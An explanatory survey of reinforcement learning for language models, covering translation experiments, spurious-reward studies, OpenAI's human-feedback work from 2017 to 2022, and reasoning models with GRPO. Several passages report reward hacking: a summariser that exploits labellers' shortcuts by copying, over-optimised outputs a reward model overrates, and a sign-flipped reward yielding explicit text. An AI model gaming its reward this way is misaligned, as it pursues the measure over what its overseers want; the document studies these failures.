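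The best version gained between 0.46 and 0.75 points. Random samples worked better than beam search outputs, which tend to be nearly identical. The learned baseline made no difference, so noise in the gradient was apparently not the main problem. Wu, Tian and colleagues suspected that the trained model concentrated its probability on so few translations that a single sample represented them well. If so, training was also unlikely to find different translations.

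They then added 4 million Chinese and 7 million English sentences that had no human translations, and translated them by machine. With this extra data, maximum-likelihood training alone raised the Chinese–English score from 24.29 to 26.13. Reinforcement learning raised it to 26.73, above the 26.40 of the best system in a 2017 competition. The method still helped a very strong system, but the extra data had helped three times as much. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, was less positive. It said that reinforcement learning had produced some gains in isolated experiments but had difficulty improving on stronger baselines.

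### How far a token can climb

Choshen and colleagues looked for the reason in a simulation that reduced translation to the choice of a single token. The simulated model had 30,715 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, with starting values taken from a trained Transformer. One token, the target, earned a reward of 2. The other tokens that started among the ten most probable earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. They then ran REINFORCE to see whether the target would become the most probable token.

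The target reached first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second. Targets that started below fourth place hardly gained any probability even after a million steps, which the team estimated to be about as many as real training provides. These results required a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value, because lower rates brought no improvement. Minimum risk training did little better, succeeding when the target started second but struggling when it started third.

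This is again the problem of rare successes, and the lack of a baseline in the simulation made it worse. Until REINFORCE samples the target, it keeps reinforcing the more probable tokens that earn a reward of 1.

The team's real translation model ranked the reference token first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the rest, it ranked that token fourth or lower. On these figures, REINFORCE would have almost no chance of correcting about one token in six.

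The simulation is too pessimistic in that it models each context separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every context, so an update on one sentence can improve another. The count of wrong tokens is also too high, because it includes synonyms that might be just as good as the word in the reference. However, the simulated reward had no noise, which made learning easier than in practice.

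### Growing peakier without a useful reward

The team also trained a real German–English Transformer with REINFORCE. The reward was the average BLEU score over random completions of the sentence, similar to SeqGAN's method. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Lower entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, so its predictions had become peakier. More reference tokens now ranked first and fewer ranked second, but the number at each lower rank changed little, as the simulation had predicted.

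Choshen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output. This reward carried no information about translation quality, yet BLEU rose to 30.72.

In theory, REINFORCE with a constant reward has no effect on average. But individual updates still change the model, and most of them make it peakier. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and both always earn a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, REINFORCE raises the sampled token's logit by one minus its probability and lowers the other's by the same amount.

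| Sampled token | How often | Change in first token's logit | First token's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | +0.3 | 81% |
| Second | 30% | −0.7 | 37% |

The average change in the logit is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, as the theory requires. But seven times out of ten, the update makes the more likely token even more likely. The average entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.54 because the effects on entropy do not cancel out. The team observed the same thing at full scale, where a single step with a constant reward, repeated for 10,000 sets of starting logits, lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In real training, each context comes up only a handful of times, so the model mostly samples and reinforces tokens that are already likely.

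Choshen and colleagues concluded that at least part of the gain in BLEU might come from this effect. They pointed to the adversarial text generators, where lowering the temperature had worked as well as training against a discriminator. They also found that the model stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline to make the average reward zero. A baseline should normally help, so this suggested that the gain had come from raising the probability of whatever the model sampled.

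Peakiness is an incomplete explanation, however. If a system always picks its most probable token, making that token more probable leaves the translation unchanged. BLEU can rise only if some tokens change rank or if beam search compares whole translations differently. In the constant-reward run, tokens did change rank, in much the same pattern as with the BLEU reward. The experiments do not show why an uninformative reward would move the correct tokens up.

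### The reply: adapting to a new domain

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that the model in the first test had too little left to learn from the reward, because Choshen and colleagues had applied reinforcement learning to data the model had already been trained on. They tried this too, with a small Transformer trained on 159,392 German–English sentence pairs from talks. They also took a model trained on 3.9 million pairs from other sources and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to the talks. The reward was BLEU in both cases.

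They compared several ways of scaling the reward. Plain REINFORCE uses the unscaled BLEU score, from 0 to 1. Two variants allow negative rewards. One rescales BLEU to run from −0.5 to 0.5, and the other subtracts a running average of past rewards as a baseline. The last column of the table shows a measure of peakiness, the relative increase in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens during adaptation.

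| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Increase in top-ten probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 48.5% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 | 44.1% |
| Rescaled rewards | 34.30 | 23.50 | 43.5% |
| Average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 44.9% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 44.6% |
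| Likelihood training on the new references | – | 29.38 | 16.7% |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model peakier than any other method did, but BLEU fell, so the table lists the starting model's score. With a learning rate ten times lower, the constant reward raised BLEU by only 0.09 points. Informative rewards raised it by 2.3 to 6.7 points, and most of that gain depended on allowing negative updates.

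The same-domain result is weaker evidence against Choshen and colleagues because the constant reward increased the top-ten probability by only 1.4%, compared with 11.5% for plain REINFORCE. The run therefore hardly tested whether peakiness can raise BLEU. The two studies also used different data and models, and neither study explains why a constant reward raised BLEU by 0.41 points in one and 0.01 in the other.

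Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied exploration by changing the temperature at which the model sampled its training outputs. In the same domain, a higher temperature moved more of the reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, so unlikely tokens can rise in rank in a real network. In the new domain, more exploration lowered BLEU, from 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8 to 21.58 at 1.2, probably because a model in an unfamiliar domain samples too many bad translations when it explores widely. The run at 0.8 was also peakier, so peakiness and quality sometimes rise together.

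Choshen and colleagues' proof about minimum risk training is still valid, although the method was the best form of reinforcement learning in both of these tests. Their claim that the starting model must already be nearly right holds only in a weaker form. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed that all the methods would fail from a random start, but their starting model was far from right in the new domain and still improved by several points. The suspicion that gains have little to do with the reward is not true in general, though it may be correct for gains of a few tenths of a point on data the model was already trained on.

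Most translation teams worked with that kind of data. The results also show why a team in a new domain might have ignored reinforcement learning. The team needed reference translations to compute BLEU, and ordinary training on those references scored 2.3 points higher than the best reinforcement learning method. Kiegeland and Kreutzer saw the opportunity for reinforcement learning in situations with rewards but no references. In 2019, those rewards mostly came from user feedback, and star ratings from users had proved useless at eBay.

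### Random rewards for reasoning models

Six years after the constant-reward control, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar experiment. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly meaningless rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
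|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues cited the work of Choshen and colleagues as one of several earlier hints that reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model can already do. The constant reward that Choshen and colleagues used as a control would have no effect in Shao and colleagues' setup, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers, which leaves zero. Random rewards still change the model because some answers score above the average and others below it.

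Much of the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful tendency, mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse.

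Random rewards favour no particular habit, so something else had to make the model change in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm makes several updates with each batch of answers and stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, which would be 1.08, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Random rewards can therefore raise the probability of likely tokens further than that of unlikely ones. Without clipping, the random-reward runs became erratic, and only some improved. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blamed the algorithm. Random rewards left performance flat with two simpler methods, but could raise or lower it considerably with GRPO.

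In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed the role of clipping. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off. The model became peakier with clipping and less peaky without it, but accuracy could rise either way, so better performance did not depend on greater peakiness, as in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments.

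Chen and colleagues proposed that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their sampled answers are right, so mislabelling does less damage. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it does not explain why they improve, because in Chen and colleagues' formula the expected damage exactly equals the signal that correct rewards would have provided. The average signal is therefore zero however strong the model is.

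Memorisation is another possible explanation. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen could complete about 58–60% of MATH-500 problems from partial prompts, but at most 3% of problems from a 2025 competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only accurate rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recalling answers. Chen and colleagues objected that a Llama model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model also improved with random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% in one run before training became unstable. But they noted that its base model and its teacher both showed signs of having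 seen MATH-500, so the result does not rule out memorisation.

Part of the gain may also come from how it was measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that the study underestimated the model's ability before training, since other evaluations with standard prompts gave higher scores. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the critique replied that a better test might raise the scores after training just as much, and the critics agreed that ideally the same test should be used for both versions. Shao and colleagues had themselves found that the score before training depended heavily on the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it.

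Experiments that vary the task offer the most useful comparison with the translation debate. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle, and concluded that such effects appear where a model is already strong. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on competition problems written after the Qwen model's training, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. By February 2026, they had revised their abstract to warn that gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

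## OpenAI's work with human preferences, 2017 to 2022

The many automatic rewards available to translation researchers tracked quality only roughly. People can often tell a good result from a bad one, but their time is too expensive to spend on every output a model produces during training. From 2017, a group at OpenAI trained reward models to stand in for human judges, first for games and simulated robots and later for language models. The language models grew from 774 million parameters in 2019 to 175 billion in 2022.

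### Comparing clips of games and robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot easily demonstrate it or score it with a formula. One was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's recent behaviour.

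The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula and added up the rewards for the separate moments of a clip. If clips A and B have total rewards a and b, and the person prefers A, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) )

Suppose the network gives three moments of clip A rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and three moments of clip B rewards of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1 and 0, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. The loss is calculated as in ordinary next-token training, but with a vocabulary of two, A and B. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training raises A's total and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27, the predicted chance that the person prefers B. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's total and raises B's in proportion to 0.73.

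People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. If A's total were 10 points higher than B's, choosing B by mistake would produce a loss of 10 and distort the network. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss never exceeds 3.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agents improved on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost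 about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, so human feedback no longer cost far more than computing.

Collecting new comparisons throughout training was important. When the team collected all of them at the beginning, using a program in place of human judges, one agent learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early behaviour and had captured only part of the goal.

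These agents could start from random networks because a robot that moves at random will sometimes stay upright slightly longer than usual, and a person can reward that. Starting from random networks had rarely worked for text.

### The LSTM prototype

Christiano next wanted to apply the method to language models, as a step towards training more capable AI systems to do what people want. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled building a prototype in mid-2017 with help from Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. The prototype used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a type of recurrent network) and "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

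This is direct evidence that a team tried reinforcement learning on a language model and then set the system aside. Christiano gave no measurements and did not say what was wrong with the system. A weak base model is a plausible cause, because the group succeeded two years later with a much stronger one. But by then the group also had more people and better software.

The group pursued the idea further in 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team to fine-tune language models. According to Christiano, the team had to build significant infrastructure for large models because other researchers were developing GPT-2 at the same time. The team finished its first project in 2019.

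### GPT-2 and the best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict the text of web pages. The model generated four texts for each prompt, and a worker hired through the labelling company Scale AI picked the best. Choosing among four texts instead of two let the worker give more information for each prompt they read. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer, and learned to give the chosen text the highest reward.

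The team then trained a second copy of GPT-2 to maximise

R(y) = r(y) − β log( q(y)/p(y) )

where r(y) is the reward model's score. The second term averages to the KL penalty of Jaques and colleagues, with q for the model in training, p for the original and β in place of their constant c. The team scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's texts. If training makes a summary a million times more probable, the penalty is 13.8β. With the β of 0.03 that the team used for summaries of Reddit posts, this costs 0.41 standard deviations of reward. With the 0.1 used for news articles, it costs 1.38.

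The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. A full run used about 2 million generated texts, far more than people could have judged.

To check the method, the team replaced the human workers with a program that chose the more positive text, as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, training on the learned reward worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. Because the true reward was known, the team could estimate the best possible result for a given amount of drift from the original model. After 2 million texts, the trained model was still well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. Without the KL penalty, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

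### Style from 5,000 comparisons

In the first tasks with human judges, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens. Judges chose the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After training on 5,000 choices, the model was preferred to the original GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. On 77% of excerpts, judges also preferred it to a model trained on the Amazon classifier, so training on human judgements worked better here than training on an automatic substitute.

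Neither training on 20,000 choices nor collecting new choices as the model changed improved the results further. A translation model, by contrast, had learned nothing from eBay's 148,000 star ratings. The instructions in OpenAI's work were much clearer, and so was the property people judged. The base model may also have helped, since Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier evidence that language models need very few labelled examples to learn to classify sentiment.

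### Summaries that copied

For the harder task of summarization, the team collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and retrained the reward model 19 times as new choices came in. The table gives the share of texts for which a majority of three workers preferred the resulting model's summary to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
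|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| The human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the source text, so it had probably not learned to summarise well. Ziegler and colleagues found that it mostly copied, and they called their models "smart copiers". On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences were copied whole from the source, and on news articles 98% were. It did choose what to copy, and usually skipped greetings and other preambles, but the original GPT-2 skipped them too.

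Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model for statements that the source did not support. The copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. The model trained on human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, because it wrote in its own words and often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

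Workers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy does not explain why. The instructions told workers to penalise false statements but did not mention copying. Workers could judge a summary quickly by just looking for copied sentences, and the researchers suspected that many did. The reward model then learned this shortcut from them. The summarisation model exploited this weakness in human judgement, much as Paulus, Xiong and Socher had seen an earlier model exploit ROUGE.

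The labels were also noisy. When choosing among four texts, two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the workers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Since the labels fed straight into a running experiment, Scale often identified a careless worker only after the reward model had trained on that worker's answers. A model trained on 60,000 choices beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts, which suggests that random differences between runs were large. Ziegler and colleagues named data quality as the limiting factor and planned to collect labels in separate batches.

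A programming error showed that the method could train a model to write fluent text that was as bad as possible by the workers' standards. In an experiment on positive text, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would also have rewarded drifting away from natural language and produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the KL term, so the penalty still favoured fluent text. Workers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

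### An independent test of a learned reward

In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues, based mainly in Darmstadt, published a smaller study with a cleaner comparison, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE-1, people rated only 39% as good.

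The team's best reward model took the article and the summary as input, without a human reference, and had a correlation of 0.51. It used BERT, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. Replacing BERT with two older ways of representing text, while keeping the same ratings and loss, gave correlations of 0.32 and 0.35. Pretraining therefore improved the reward as well as the writing, though a different design that also used BERT reached only 0.33.

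Böhm and colleagues then took an existing system that selects sentences by reinforcement learning and has a second, fixed network rephrase them. They replaced its ROUGE reward with the learned one:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 |
| Learned from human ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 |

The new version scored lower on ROUGE, but three people who rated 20 articles preferred it for 75% of them and the original for 15%. The summarisation experiments of 2017 lacked this kind of comparison, in which the reward changed but the basic system stayed the same. It shows that a better reward could help even without a large language model generating the text. However, the test was very small, and the team also added a length limit to its version.

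### Larger models and better labels

OpenAI's next project changed both the labelling and the model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters in the style of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The team first trained the models on human summaries of Reddit posts, then collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model and ran PPO with a KL penalty.

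They sent the comparisons to labellers in large batches, which left time to check the answers. They wrote detailed instructions, trained every labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because chance agreement is higher for a pair (50%) than for a four-way choice, but the large gap between labellers and researchers had disappeared.

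Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had ordinary training on human summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65% even after a correction for length. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over its supervised version. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the human ones.

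The summaries were no longer mainly copies. The extra size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the smaller model was less than twice as large as the GPT-2 used in 2019. Starting from a model trained on human summaries probably helped a great deal. When Ziegler and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of copied sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. But only 11 of those 30 summaries were accurate, so starting from such a model was not enough by itself.

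### When the reward model stops working

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a model against a reward model. They trained a series of models with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with human ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model kept predicting better summaries while labellers liked them less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

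This over-optimization happens because the reward model learns from a limited range of summaries. With strong training, the language model produces unusual texts that the reward model overrates, like the gibberish reply in the earlier example of a weak KL penalty.

Without using reinforcement learning, the team generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries earlier, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by the reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with them on 62% of those pairs. ROUGE thus became less useful for comparing summaries as the models improved.

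The gains required about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model and thousands of hours of labellers' time for the comparisons. The team lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting high-quality human summaries for supervised training, so the study does not show whether comparisons were a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

### From summaries to instructions

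Christiano said the results looked ready for use in products, and part of the team turned to OpenAI's commercial models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The biggest change was the task. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. About 46% asked the model to generate text, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary. Such requests have no single right answer to compare the model's output with, so BLEU and ROUGE would have been little use.

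Training had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, wrote model answers. GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so this produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs for training a reward model.
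3. The imitation model trained with PPO on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels.

The team used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, even when training the largest GPT-3 model. This saved compute, and the team had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though this does not mean that the smaller model knew more. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, and it often continued a request instead of answering it. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

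Showing GPT-3 some examples of requests with good answers corrected part of this problem, and training it to imitate the contractors corrected more. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time, and to the imitation model 73% of the time. The last figure is the best measure of what the reinforcement learning stage added, but it combines the effect of the algorithm with that of the rankings, which the imitation model did not learn from.

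Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT's advantage also held for prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The new training had a cost. PPO lowered performance on several standard tests, including question answering and translation from French to English. The team called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data:

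E[ r(y) − β log( q(y)/p(y) ) ] + γ E[ log q(w) ]

Here p is the imitation model, w is a text from the original training data, and γ sets the weight of the added term. Google's translation team had similarly mixed reward and likelihood in 2016. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward without fully restoring the test scores. Even with the added term, InstructGPT remained slightly behind GPT-3 on translation and some reading tests.

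The contractors' preferences again affected the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues had told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could predict the result accurately. It also accepted false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

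Imitation and reinforcement learning took far less computing than pretraining. For the largest model, imitation took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second) and reinforcement learning took 60, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A company that already had GPT-3 could improve the model's answers more with this additional training than by making the model a hundred times larger, at least for the requests its customers sent.

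### Separating the changes

The form of the reward changed little over these five years. The base model, the task and the collection of labels changed much more:

| Project | Model trained | Task | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Small networks, random start | Games and simulated robots | 700 to 5,500 pairs of clips per task |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Style and summaries | 5,000 or 60,000 choices among four, with limited quality control |
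| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3 style, up to 6.7 billion | Summaries of Reddit posts | About 65,000 pairs, in batches, from closely supervised labellers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | Customers' requests | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, plus written answers |

All three language projects used PPO with a KL penalty and a reward model trained on human choices between texts. A new algorithm therefore cannot explain most of the progress between 2019 and 2022, although the later teams improved details, such as using separate networks for the policy and for PPO's estimates of future reward.

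The other changes happened together, so comparing one project with the next cannot show how much each contributed. Some experiments within a single project are more informative. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the models' accuracy in predicting human preferences by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters would add between five and six points. Getting the same gain from more data alone would take roughly 30 times as many comparisons, if the trend continued that far. Larger pretrained models therefore reduced the amount of human feedback needed to train a reward model of a given accuracy, and they also produced better text to judge.

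Those figures don't measure how carefully people made the comparisons, and no experiment in these studies varied label quality while keeping the model fixed. The evidence that label quality matters comes from the copying in 2019. The researchers traced it partly to the workers' shortcuts, and it disappeared after they changed both the labelling and the starting model.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI gave customers models trained by imitation before it gave them models trained with reinforcement learning. Many of the prompts for the 2022 study came from users of early InstructGPT models, which had learned only from written demonstrations. Christiano later compared two subsequent models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Citing head-to-head comparisons, he described the difference as real but modest. He thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect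 if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations.

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods. The base model was newer, from the GPT-3.5 series, and the data included conversations. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data for supervised training. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models and ran several rounds of PPO.

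ChatGPT showed known weaknesses of learned rewards. OpenAI attributed its wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same bias toward length in their reward model two years earlier. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

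ChatGPT also gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. OpenAI said this was hard to fix partly because during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". The reward model had learned which answers people preferred, and people can prefer an answer that is false.

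## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had no source of truth for ChatGPT's answers in general, but mathematics and programming problems often have one. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, or run code on test cases, and return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which researchers call a verifiable reward.

Training on verifiable rewards returned to the method of 2015, which used an automatic score and a simple policy gradient to further train a model that had already learned by maximum likelihood. In translation, this method had mostly added a few BLEU points, but in 2025 it raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

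### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model had learned to correct its mistakes and to switch to another approach when one wasn't working.

The main test was AIME, a 15-problem competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems (9% according to the post's appendix) and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to think about each problem. The compute scales were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying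 the compute.

The post did not specify the algorithm, the reward, the base model or the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor them without training them to look acceptable. Outsiders therefore learned that reinforcement learning had worked, but not how to reproduce the result.

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Nature published the same work that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher called the model "quite influential."

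### Group-relative policy optimization

DeepSeek had introduced its algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, normally trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to predict the eventual reward from each partial answer. Those predictions serve as the baseline. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and answer i receives the advantage

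Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight sampled answers end in 12, 15, 9, 12, 144, 15, 7 and 24. Two are right, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the two right answers more likely and every token of the six wrong answers less likely, even the tokens in sound steps.

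The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are right:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. In the earlier example with two options, the average gradient was p(1 − p). With large groups, the division changes this to √(p(1 − p)). If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average gradient rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1. But the division cannot help a group with no successes, and at that success rate, 85% of groups of 16 have no successes.

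The division may not matter much in practice. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 34.24 on eight mathematics tests when trained with GRPO and 34.23 when trained with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the three methods as different ways of handling the same standard deviation.

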